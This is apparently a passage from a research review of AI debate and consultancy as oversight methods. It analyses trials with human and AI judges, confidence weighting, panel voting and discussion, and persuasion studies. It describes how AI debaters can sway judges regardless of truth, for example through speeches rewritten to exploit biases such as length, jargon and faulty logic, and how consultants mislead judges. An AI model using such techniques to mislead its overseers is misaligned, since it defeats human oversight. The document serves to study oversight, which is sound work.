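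The consultancy judges in Carro and colleagues' trial seem to have detected almost none of the consultant's wrong answers. Of the 80 judges, 34 switched. If the consultant disagreed with half of the judges and only those 40 switched, 85% of the 40 adopted the consultant's answer. The correction and misleading rates are both close to 50%, the rate that would result if judges always adopted the consultant's answer.

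The last two rows of the table bear on how to weight a judge who has changed sides. After the technology debates, switched verdicts were right much more often than unchanged ones. After the COVID-19 debates, they were right less often. The share of switches that end at the right answer depends on how many judges were right to begin with:

share of switches that are corrections = (1 − a)c / ((1 − a)c + am)

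As before, a is the share of first verdicts that are right, c is the correction rate and m is the misleading rate. When few judges start out right, most can only switch from a wrong verdict to a right one. Giving extra weight to judges who changed their minds would have helped with the technology claims and hurt with the COVID-19 claims, even though the correction rate was well above the misleading rate in both.

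### How solid the gain from debate is

The gain in the technology trial, from 41.3% to 57.6%, is statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests (p = 0.028). But the true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 49%, based on 19 of 54 judges, and the true misleading rate anywhere from 4% to 24%, based on four of 38.

The debate group's low starting accuracy, 41.3%, is another reason for caution. Judges who guess between two statements should be right about half the time, and the consultancy group started at 51.3%. If the debate group's low start was partly bad luck, some of its wrong guesses would have become right had the judges simply answered again. The trial had no group that answered twice without reading any arguments, so the size of this effect is unknown. The two groups' final accuracies, 57.6% and 48.8%, are close enough that the difference could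 be due to chance.

Two other groups in the same study help settle the question. Their members also judged a debate alone and gave a second verdict before a group discussion.

| | Verdicts | Right at first | Right after the debate | Correction rate | Misleading rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 35% | 11% |
| Before a discussion among people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 34% | 11% |
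| Before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 35% | 26% |
| All three | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 35% | 16% |

The correction rate barely varies between the groups. The misleading rate is much higher in the third group, for no obvious reason, since at this stage its members had done the same task as the others. Across all the groups, 58 judges switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it, a difference that chance would very rarely produce. Debate therefore probably helps on questions like these, but by about 10 percentage points instead of 16.

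Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changes what people believe about related questions. After reading a debate about one claim, 89 judges gave a verdict on a different claim about the same subject. For example, a judge convinced by a debate that supersonic airliners existed might then correctly judge that a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first claim and 58.4% on the second. They take this as a sign that the benefit of debate transfers to related claims, but 58.4% is not significantly better than guessing.

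### Judges with mistaken beliefs

Rahman and colleagues report in their abstract that debate improved accuracy by 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptics. These figures compare final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after consultancy. Between the first and second verdicts, debate improved both groups' accuracy equally.

| | Debate: before, after | Consultancy: before, after |
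|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |

The groups differed only in how they responded to consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. When a consultant argued for a wrong answer to judges who were right, mainstream judges gave in 61% of the time and sceptics 39%. Perhaps people who trust scientific authorities also trust an AI system that cites scientific papers. But the effect of debate, relative to consultancy, did not clearly depend on beliefs in a statistical model that allowed for repeated verdicts by the same person (p = 0.13).

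The version that Rahman and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference adds human judges who assessed claims about climate change. Across COVID-19 and climate change, judges' final accuracy was 4 to 10 points higher with debate than with consultancy. The 10-point gain came from the COVID-19 trial, so the gain on climate claims was presumably smaller.

Carro and colleagues also asked each judge about the general subject before the debate and grouped the judges by their beliefs. Among judges who started with a false general belief, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% after debate, so they were still wrong more often than right. Among those who started with a true one, it rose from 62% to 70%. Debate corrected almost the same share of wrong verdicts in both groups, 36% (13 of 36) and 33% (6 of 18). The first group gained more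 because it had twice as many wrong verdicts to correct.

In both trials, debate corrected about the same share of wrong verdicts regardless of what the judge had believed beforehand. This is encouraging for oversight because developers cannot expect every judge to start with sound beliefs. However, the results do not show that debate can lead most judges on a panel to the right verdict when they all start with the same false belief.

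### When the AI is usually right

Tests in which a consultant defends a randomly chosen answer are useful, but people normally consult an AI system that gives the answer it considers best. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation in two experiments. They told participants that the AI system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and chose questions on which it was right 75% of the time. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language that few people know.

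In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, gave a probability for their answer, talked with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and then answered again. Half first read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. Accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but accepting the AI's answer every time would have given 75%.

Each participant faced exactly one question on which the AI's original answer was wrong, which makes 192 such cases. Participants ended up right in 72 of them, or 37.5%. On the other questions they were right about 82% of the time. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations to find out what had helped:

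- In 40 cases, participants caught the AI contradicting itself, or pieced the answer together from its replies to several questions.
- In 20 cases, the AI had changed its answer and argued for the right one.
- In the other 12, participants learned nothing useful, entered the opposite of what they meant, already knew the answer or looked it up against the rules.

Questioning the AI therefore let participants overcome its error in only about a fifth of the 192 cases. Looking for contradictions will also become less useful as AI systems become more consistent.

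Reading arguments for both answers made participants more sceptical of the AI. Talking to it multiplied the odds they gave its answer by about 3 if they had read both arguments and by about 5 if they had not. Participants who had read both were also more accurate when the AI was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. Overall, they were 73% accurate and the others 69%, which is not a clear difference. Offering a bonus for good questioning had no detectable effect.

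The second experiment gave people much more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they gave one probability before reading an answer from GPT-4, a second after reading it, and a third after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

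The lists did not improve accuracy: people with them were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%. Among the first 67 participants, those with lists did slightly but significantly worse. This difference disappeared among the remaining 39, whom the researchers offered $15 for every right answer, but that group was also smaller. The quality of the lists was part of the problem. Recchia and colleagues asked experts to assess the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and the experts thought only 39% of those suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

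Worse, the research itself made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong. Their written explanations suggest that this happened because, when they found nothing that contradicted the AI, they took this as evidence that it was right. That inference is reasonable only if the search would probably have uncovered a mistake. One participant admitted to barely understanding the question and went with the AI because it is usually correct.

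A further ten people answered the same questions with no AI help and were right 73% of the time, about as often as everyone else. Their individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 points among people who saw only the AI's answer. If every answer had the same independent 74% chance of being right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points. The smaller spread among people who saw only the AI's answer suggests that they mostly got the same questions right and wrong, probably by following the AI. A vote among them would largely repeat the AI's answers, whereas a vote among people who had not seen its answer could correct some of its mistakes. Ten people are too few to be sure of this.

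Deferring to the AI can also make human oversight look better than it is. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues reported that people working with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that participants who answered factual questions correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Relying on one's own confidence in this way is sensible, but it stops working as oversight once the AI knows everything the judge knows.

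Recchia and colleagues knew of no trial in which any oversight procedure had beaten this kind of consultancy with human judges and a frontier model. Rahman and colleagues' results show why it is hard to beat. Their judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant defended the right answer and 37% when it defended the wrong one, nearly the same as in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment. If those rates held with a consultant who was right 75% of the time, judges would be right 72% of the time, slightly more often than after debate. Consultancy would match debate if the consultant were right about 70% of the time.

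If developers use the verdicts for training, the difference between how often true and false arguments win matters as well as accuracy, because the system also learns from that difference. In the COVID-19 trial, a consultant won the judge's approval 84% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 63% when arguing for the wrong one, a difference of 21 points. For a debater, the rates were 70% and 30%, a difference of 40 points. By this measure, debate gave about twice as much incentive to argue for the truth.

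### Confidence before the arguments

Carro and colleagues split judges by their confidence in their first verdict, using cutoffs of 50, 70 and the median. With each cutoff, the less confident judges gained 3.8 to 4.6 percentage points more from debate than the more confident judges, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

Rahman and colleagues' data show a stronger pattern. The number of debates in each row of the table and the accuracy before each debate can be calculated from the rates they report.

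| First confidence | Debates | Right before | Right after | Correction rate | Misleading rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 60 | 57% | 77% | 62% | 12% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 159 | 56% | 67% | 50% | 20% |
| Strong (70–100) | 229 | 70% | 71% | 33% | 13% |

Accuracy rose by 20 points among unsure judges and by only one point among confident judges. Confident judges had less room to improve, but that does not explain why, among judges who were wrong, the confident ones switched only half as often as the unsure ones. Unsure judges gave up right answers no more often than confident judges did, so they were not simply easier to sway. However, the lowest-confidence group is small and many verdicts came from the same people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

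Being unsure made judges open to correction in debate, but in consultancy it left them open to persuasion in either direction. Consultancy corrected 54% of the unsure judges who were wrong but misled 41% of those who were right.

Judges who were strongly confident in their first verdicts were right 70% of the time before the debate, compared with 56% for the others. After the debate, the initially confident judges were no longer more accurate. Weighting the second verdicts by confidence stated before the debate would have given the most weight to judges who were, if anything, slightly less accurate than the least confident ones.

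### Confidence after the arguments

Judges' second confidence rating, given after the debate, does better. Carro and colleagues used it to calculate selective accuracy for a combined group of judges, some of whom only read a debate and some of whom read one before a discussion among people.

| Lowest confidence kept | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|
| No threshold | 61.3% |
| 75 | 74.0% |
| 85 | 75.0% |

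The threshold of 85 keeps about 60 verdicts, or 27.6%. The verdicts below it must have been right about 56% of the time. A 19-point gap in accuracy between the two groups would rarely arise by chance in a sample this size, so confidence after debate does help somewhat to distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. Under the log-odds weighting formula, a verdict from the confident group should count about four and a half times as much as one from the rest.

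The exact weights are much less certain than the gap itself. The 75% is based on 60 verdicts, so it has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Raising the threshold from 75 to 85 barely improved accuracy, and even the most confident judges were wrong a quarter of the time. Dropping the other 72% of verdicts would also lose a lot of information, especially if the confident judges mostly answered the easier questions. A developer would then have few verdicts on the questions where human oversight matters most.

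These confidence ratings can't be read as probabilities either. Carro and colleagues' scale ran from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100 ("extremely confident"), but someone who guesses between two answers has a 50% chance of being right. A rating of 40 may just mean "not very sure". A recalibration curve would solve this problem.

Rahman and colleagues treated ratings as probabilities and calculated Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, and someone who said 70% after every debate would score 0.21, slightly better than the debate judges did. The judges' ratings could still help separate right verdicts from wrong ones, because overconfidence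 can raise the Brier score even when confident verdicts are more often right. Rahman and colleagues found the most overconfidence in ratings above 80%.

Khan and colleagues' judges, by contrast, were slightly underconfident after debate. They had been trained and selected, and they could rely on verified quotations. A recalibration curve from one of these trials would make the confidence ratings in the other less accurate, so each new group of judges and each new kind of question probably needs its own curve.

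Confidence also depends on the procedure. In Carro and colleagues' trial, average confidence rose from 58.2 to 67.9 in debate, while accuracy also rose. In consultancy, confidence rose further, from 57.4 to 73.4, although accuracy fell slightly. The extra confidence probably came from hearing a fluent argument that nobody contradicted. Rahman and colleagues also found that, among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by about 20 points in consultancy and 10 in debate. If a developer pooled verdicts from both procedures and weighted them by stated confidence, the less accurate consultancy verdicts would get more weight.

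### AI models as judges

Debate does not reliably help AI judges. Carro and colleagues tested several models on the same claims, most of which the models could already judge. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% and that of the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 narrowly missed statistical significance.

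Claude Sonnet 4's misleading rate, the share of its right answers that became wrong, was 10% (17 of 162), compared with 11% for the 92 human judges who only read a debate. Its correction rate was 18% (5 of 28), about half theirs. The main difference is that Claude started out right far more often. If 85% of the human judges had started out right, and their misleading and correction rates had stayed the same, debate would have reduced their accuracy too.

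To create AI judges with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold a true or a false belief about the general subject. Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 91% to 93% after debate when it was given a true belief, and fell from 13% to 8% when it was given a false one. Unlike the human judges, it moved towards whichever belief it had been given. But the researchers had told it both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so it may have been playing the assigned role instead of weighing the arguments.

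Rahman and colleagues had better results with assigned identities. They gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. When the debaters knew these details, GPT-4o with an assigned identity was right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without one. Carro and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ in how strongly an assigned belief overrides what a model already knows.

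### Easy questions and untrained debaters

All these trials used questions with two possible answers. Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no specialist checked them. Their questions were hard only because few people know the facts, and judging them didn't require a long chain of reasoning. A judge who can recognise a plausible account of supersonic flight may be much less able to find an error in a long proof or a large program, even when a debater points to it.

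The human judges may also have been helped by already knowing some of the relevant facts, an advantage that would disappear with more capable systems. When the debaters disagree about a simple fact, one of them can cite a date, a name or a well-known aircraft that some judges will recognise. If every relevant fact is new to the judge, both sides could offer details that sound equally convincing.

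Most importantly, the debaters had not been trained to win. Carro and colleagues, like Rahman and colleagues, told ordinary models to argue for an assigned answer. Such models are trained to be truthful, so they may argue less well for something false. Carro and colleagues had to make their debaters stick to an assigned general position, because two truthful models might otherwise have said the same thing in different words.

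Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive without training them. They generated up to 16 versions of each argument and used another model to select the most persuasive. With AI judges, this made debate more accurate, because it helped debaters more when they defended right answers than wrong ones, but it made consultancy less accurate. The result supports debate, but choosing the best of 16 arguments selects much less strongly for arguments that exploit a judge's weaknesses than thousands of rounds of training would.

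The researchers, not the debaters, also chose the false statements in advance, so an 11% misleading rate is an average over ordinary falsehoods. The rate could be much higher for claims that a system picked to exploit judges' errors.

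## Panel experiments: voting, weighted voting and discussion

Each judge in the trials above gave a verdict alone. A developer could instead ask several judges the same question and count their votes equally, give more weight to the more confident judges, or let the judges discuss the question before voting. UK AISI raises all three options and cites two psychology experiments. In one, pairs of people did better by sharing how confident they were. In the other, short discussions made a large crowd more accurate.

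### When two people beat the better one

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) gave pairs of people a visual task. Two displays of six striped patches appeared one after the other, for 85 milliseconds each, and one patch in one display had slightly more contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose the display they thought contained that patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer.

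The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, s, which is how steeply the reliability of their choices rose with contrast. They then compared four formulas for predicting the pair's sensitivity. The last three columns of the table show each formula's prediction when one partner has a sensitivity of 1 and the other has 1, 0.5 or 0.3.

| What the partners share | Sensitivity of the pair | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.3 |
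|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only, with a coin toss to settle disagreements | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Choices, plus a record of who is usually right | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Confidence | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 0.92 |
| What each saw and how reliable it was | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.41 | 1.12 | 1.04 |

The confidence formula fitted the results best. It predicts that a pair will beat its better member only if the weaker member has at least 41% of the better one's sensitivity. In the first experiment, 15 pairs with similar sensitivities beat their better members. In the second, the researchers secretly added noise to one partner's display on some trials. The pairs then gained nothing on average, and most of those in which the weaker member had less than about 40% of the better one's sensitivity did worse than the better member alone.

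Two further experiments separated the effects of confidence and track record. Pairs who saw only each other's choices gained nothing, even though they learned the right answer after every trial. Pairs who could talk still gained without ever learning the right answers.

A weak partner can make joint decisions worse because, in the model, confidence is the strength of what a person saw divided by that person's own noise. Someone who sees mostly noise will sometimes mistake it for a strong signal and say so, and the better partner then defers too often. A separate recalibration curve for each judge should remove most of the loss. Without one, the problem is easy to miss. Participants did not know about the added noise, just as a reviewer may not know that a question is beyond their expertise.

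Talking also changes the confidence ratings. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* notes that partners' ratings tend to converge over repeated trials. This makes the ratings less useful for judging which partner is more likely to be right.

### Confidence follows popular opinion

Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, got the same kind of gain without conversation. In his experiment, 38 people did Bahrami and colleagues' task alone. Koriat then paired the results of people with similar accuracy and took the more confident partner's answer on each trial, after adjusting for some people being habitually surer than others. These answers were right 69.9% of the time, against 67.8% for the better member of each pair. Adding a third person raised accuracy to 71.9%.

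He then used questions that most people get wrong. Participants judged which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes had the larger area, and he deliberately included misleading pairs. The table averages the two tasks.

| | Accuracy where most people are right | Accuracy where most people are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Better member of the pair | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| More confident answer | 85.9% | 19.9% |
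| Less confident answer | 79.2% | 31.9% |

On the misleading questions, the more confident partner was more likely to be wrong. Koriat's explanation is that people answer by sampling clues and feel sure when the clues agree. People with similar experience draw on the same clues, so their confidence depends on how popular an answer is, whether or not it is right. For example, the surer of two people is probably right about whether Oslo or Copenhagen is the capital of Norway, but probably wrong about whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia.

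The more confident answers scored 3.4 points higher than the better member's answers on ordinary questions and 6.7 points lower on misleading ones. At those rates, choosing the more confident answer improves the overall score as long as fewer than about a third of the questions are misleading. An ordinary recalibration curve would not prevent the losses on misleading questions, because it averages over both kinds of question and nobody knows in advance which kind a new one is. A debater who can steer towards misleading questions could push their share above a third.

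Asking the same judge again is a poor substitute for asking a second judge. When the same people repeated the tasks a week later, the more confident of a person's two answers to an ordinary question was 2.7 points more accurate than the less confident one. When the two answers came from different people, the gap was 6.6 points. One person's two answers had a correlation of 0.63, while two different people's answers were almost uncorrelated.

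Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse*, had real pairs discuss their answers. Forty pairs compared lines, and another 40 judged statements such as "Lima, Peru is west of Miami, Florida" (it is east). In both experiments, discussion made people more accurate on ordinary questions and less accurate on misleading ones. These effects roughly cancelled, so overall accuracy did not change significantly, going from 57.7% to 57.2% for lines and from 64.4% to 66.2% for geography.

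Confidence rose on both kinds of question. When a pair settled on the wrong answer to a misleading line question, their average confidence rose from 72% to 80%. The more confident partner's answer prevailed in 58% of disagreements about lines and 65% of those about geography, so confidence influenced the outcome but often did not decide it.

Neither task allowed one partner to prove the other wrong. Koriat cites experiments by Trouche and colleagues (2014) on reasoning problems, where a good argument can show which answer is right. Participants tended to adopt the right answer once someone in their group had it, even if that person was less confident than the others. Discussion may therefore help judges who are checking a proof, if one of them has found the error and can explain it. Discussion is riskier when they are judging which of two accounts sounds more plausible.

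### Why two studies of social influence disagree

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, including the population density of Switzerland and the number of murders there in 2006. The students sat in groups of 12, in separate cubicles, and could not talk. They estimated each answer five times and earned money for accurate estimates. Between estimates they saw nothing, the group's average, or everyone's estimates.

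Some estimates were wrong by orders of magnitude, so the researchers averaged the logarithms of the estimates. For population density, where the true value was 184, the ordinary average of the first estimates was 2,644 and the average based on logarithms was 132. After people saw each other's estimates, their answers became more similar, but the error of the logarithm-based average did not fall significantly, even though people became more confident.

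The following identity helps to interpret the result:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates

If the left side stays the same while the variance shrinks, the members' own errors must have shrunk too, so the students did learn from each other. But a developer who was going to average their estimates anyway would gain nothing, and would see a narrow cluster of confident estimates instead of a wide spread that gave some sign of the uncertainty.

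Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) report the opposite in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*. They asked a live audience of 5,180 people questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and tried to agree on an answer, and finally revised their own estimates. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of initial estimates. According to Carro and colleagues, one minute of discussion was enough for this improvement.

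The experiments differed in two ways. Lorenz and colleagues' students in Zurich saw numbers without reasons, while Navajas and colleagues' participants could explain how they had reached a figure and drop a method that made no sense. The discussion groups were also separate, so a mistake in one group did not spread to the others, and averaging across groups could still cancel it. In Zurich, all 12 members of a group influenced one another, and the researchers measured the accuracy of that same group.

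The exchange of reasons can't be the whole explanation. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014), a reply to Lorenz and colleagues, cites earlier work on anonymous panels in which feedback improved accuracy whether it was statistics or arguments. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and found that the effect depends on how people's first estimates are distributed and on how far influence is concentrated in a few people. In the Zurich data, for example, the group's error did fall slightly, especially when students saw the average. Most of them had guessed too low, and a few enormous guesses had made the average too high, so moving towards it happened to help.

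The two results are therefore compatible. Lorenz and colleagues found no reliable gain from exchanging estimates within one group, and Navajas and colleagues found a large gain from discussion in many separate groups. For oversight, this favours several small panels that discuss separately over one large panel. However, both studies asked for numerical estimates, where errors on either side of the truth can cancel, whereas judges who must choose between two answers cannot settle on a value in between.

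*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes relying more on the people who are least swayed by the group. Someone who knows the answer has little reason to change it. But this rule would be risky after a debate, since a judge who ignores a sound rebuttal also looks resistant.

### Voting and discussion after a debate

Carro and colleagues tested panels on the technology claims from their debate trial. They sorted 216 judges from three of their experiments into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, then calculated how each group would have voted, rather than recruiting panels to vote. In two of these experiments, the judges went on to discuss the question, either with other people or with two AI models.

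| | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (72 panels) | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Confidence-weighted vote (same panels) | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| Individual verdicts, discussion among people (127) | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Individual verdicts, discussion with AI models (105) | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Both voting gains are statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.028 for each), but none of the other changes in the table are.

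Most of the 19-point rise in panel accuracy, from 43.1% to 62.5%, comes from the debate. Among the 216 judges, 19.9% switched to the right answer and 6.9% switched away from it, a net gain of 13 points. A majority vote then moves accuracy further from 50%. If the judges err independently, the panel accuracies correspond to individual accuracies of about 45% and 58%, also 13 points apart. Voting would then have lowered accuracy by about two points before the debate and raised it by about four afterwards.

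The evidence that weighting by confidence helped is very weak. After the debate, the weighted vote was right for 47 panels and the ordinary vote for 45. The weighted vote also led by two panels before the debate.

The trial was also a weak test of weighting, because Carro and colleagues used the judges' ratings without recalibrating them. If the weight is simply the rating, one judge can outvote two only with a rating higher than theirs combined, so the weighted vote could seldom differ from the majority. For example, a judge at 90 would lose to two judges at 70. With log-odds weights, the judge at 90 would win by 2.20 to 1.69, assuming the ratings were accurate probabilities.

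Who was on the panel mattered much more. In half of the panels, most members started with a true general belief about the subject, and in the other half most started with a false one. After the debate, the weighted vote was right for 86% of the panels where most members started with a true belief and 44% of those where most started with a false one. The second group had started at 19%, so debate seems to have helped them, although neither group's gain was significant on its own. A developer who drew all the judges from a population that shared a misconception would still get more wrong verdicts than right ones.

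The discussions among people had two to four participants and a neutral coordinator, and lasted three to ten minutes. Of the 127 participants, six switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it. With so few changes, a true gain in accuracy of more than about five points is unlikely. Average confidence still rose from 65.8 to 71.1. These judges had all just read the same debate, so they had little to tell one another, whereas Navajas and colleagues' participants could contribute different knowledge.

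In the other discussion condition, each participant exchanged messages with two AI models, one assigned to each statement, without being told what they were talking to. Nine people switched to the right answer and six switched away from it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Confidence again rose by about five points.

Carro and colleagues conclude that voting does better than discussion for human judges, but their figures compare panel decisions with individual verdicts. A fairer test would compare each discussion group's majority vote before and after its members talked. Still, if discussion changes judges' confidence but not their accuracy, the useful verdicts and confidence ratings are those judges give after the debate and before talking to anyone. A developer can collect these first and may then hold a discussion to find out why the judges disagree.

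### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also assembled panels of three or seven AI judges. As in their tests of single judges, they assigned each one a true or a false general belief. Every panel had a majority of one, and that majority held the true belief in half the panels, so overall accuracy started near 50%. Some panels had identical judges, all Claude Sonnet 4. The mixed panels drew on five models from three companies, and each judge in them also received a persona with a stated religion, race, gender, politics and disability status.

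| Panel and procedure | Judges | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, majority vote | 3 | 50.5% | 53.8% | |
| | 7 | 52.5% | 56.3% | |
| Identical, confidence-weighted vote | 3 | 52.5% | 55.3% | |
| | 7 | 63.1% | 62.1% | |
| Identical, discussion | 3 | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| | 7 | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Identical, discussion with forced consensus | 3 | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
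| Mixed, discussion | 3 | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| | 7 | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Two changes during discussion were significant. Forced consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022), and discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). None of the gains from voting was significant. Extra copies of a model don't correct an error that the copies share, and panels of seven were not significantly more accurate at the end than panels of three under any procedure.

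Some of the loss from forced consensus may come from how the panels were scored. Carro and colleagues counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, which happened in 4.1% of panels, or about 16 of 386. Only 24 panels went from a right majority to a result scored as wrong, so as many as two thirds of these may have deadlocked rather than agreed on the wrong answer. A deadlock is much less harmful than a confident mistake because a developer could send the question to another judge.

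The pressure to conform is clearer. In identical panels of three, 25.1% of judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 53.8% of judges in the minority and 5.1% of those in the majority changed their answer. Both differences are significant. The next table shows which way judges moved when the panel did not have to agree.

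| | Identical, 3 judges | Identical, 7 judges | Mixed, 3 judges | Mixed, 7 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority judges with the true belief who gave up a right answer | 25.8% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 11.1% |
| Minority judges with the false belief who adopted the right answer | 17.7% | 8.6% | 25.8% | 27.8% |

In identical panels, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, although those with the true belief were on average more confident. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may have been more persuasive, or that judges with the false belief held to it more firmly. But in panels of three, the difference was not significant after they controlled for both sides' confidence (p = 0.22). The contrast between identical and mixed panels was significant only with seven judges.

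The experiment does not show what made the mixed panels better, because they differed from the identical ones in both models and personas. They also started out more accurate. The judges on mixed panels who had been told to hold a false belief followed that instruction less closely than any other group, so discussion may have helped them mainly by prompting them to use what they already knew. A panel of models that actually held the same false belief might not benefit in the same way.

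The AI judges' confidence shows Koriat's pattern in an extreme form. Carro and colleagues measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% means confidence is uninformative. After the debate, discrimination was 83–89% for judges with a true belief but only 10–37% for those with a false one, who tended to be less confident when they were right. Agreeing with the assigned belief added 10 points to a judge's confidence, and being right added 3.5. After discussion, confidence no longer separated right from wrong answers in identical panels (44% and 48%) and did so only weakly in mixed ones (59% and 61%).

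Confidence weighting can still help such a panel if the misinformed judges are less sure than the others. With seven judges, panels with a misinformed majority were right 43% of the time after the debate under a weighted vote and 21% under an ordinary one. Panels with a well-informed majority were right 81% of the time under a weighted vote and 92% under an ordinary one. The weighted vote let confident minorities win more often, whether they were right or wrong. It raised overall accuracy here because half the panels had a misinformed majority. At these rates, it would lower overall accuracy if fewer than about a third of panels did. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels, so it is unknown whether diversity would improve a vote as well as a discussion.

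## Persuasion experiments: how far arguments move judges regardless of truth

Neither voting nor discussion reliably corrects a panel if a skilful but false argument has misled most of its judges. The debate trials with known answers found that debate helps on average, but they used ordinary arguments. Persuasion experiments measure how far an argument can move people when truth gives it no advantage, either by choosing at random which side gets the persuasive treatment or by using questions with no single right answer.

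### Rewritten speeches in detective-story debates

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story they had not read. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent person whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. Each debater described the scene, made its case and gave a rebuttal, without inventing facts. Judges earned a small bonus for a correct verdict.

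The researchers started with one ordinary debate for each of four stories. They then had a language model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal to appeal to a known weakness in human judgement:

- relying too much on the first account one hears
- taking length for quality
- overlooking faulty logic
- trusting technical-sounding language

They produced 64 rewritten debates. In some, they rewrote the speeches of the side accusing the culprit, and in others, those of the side accusing the innocent suspect.

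Rewriting one side's speeches moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95% confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2). In an evenly matched debate, a side would therefore win about 59% of verdicts if its own speeches were rewritten and 41% if its opponent's were, a swing of 17 points.

A shift of this size can lower a panel's accuracy more than a single judge's. In the earlier panel of 101 independent judges, each judge is right 60% of the time and the majority is right 98% of the time. If rewritten speeches for the wrong side lower each judge's accuracy by 8.6 points, the majority is right 61% of the time. The majority would be right 93% of the time with the smallest shift in the confidence interval and 20% of the time with the largest.

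No single device had a statistically significant effect. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for faulty logic to 11.1 for length, but only about 75 judges saw each device, too few to show which ones work. The longer speeches also contained an additional reason, and some judges may have responded to that reason instead of the length.

The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI models towards the rewritten side and moved none away from it. They regenerated the rest. Without this selection, the rewritten debates would probably have moved people less. But training a debater to win over judges would select for persuasiveness much more strongly.

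The opponents also had no chance to answer the rewritten speeches, because the researchers left their text unchanged and their rebuttals still replied to the original arguments. In a live debate, an opponent could have pointed out a faulty inference or a meaningless technical term. The trial shows how judges respond to such devices when nobody exposes them, so it is a harsher test than the procedure Irving and colleagues proposed.

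The debates were hard to judge even apart from the rewriting. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, or about 52% overall. The speaking order was the same in every version of a story, so this comparison is between two stories and the other two. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues interpret the gap as an advantage for the first speaker, who won about 60% of verdicts in both pairs. The same result would occur if the first speaker had the stronger case in most of the four stories.

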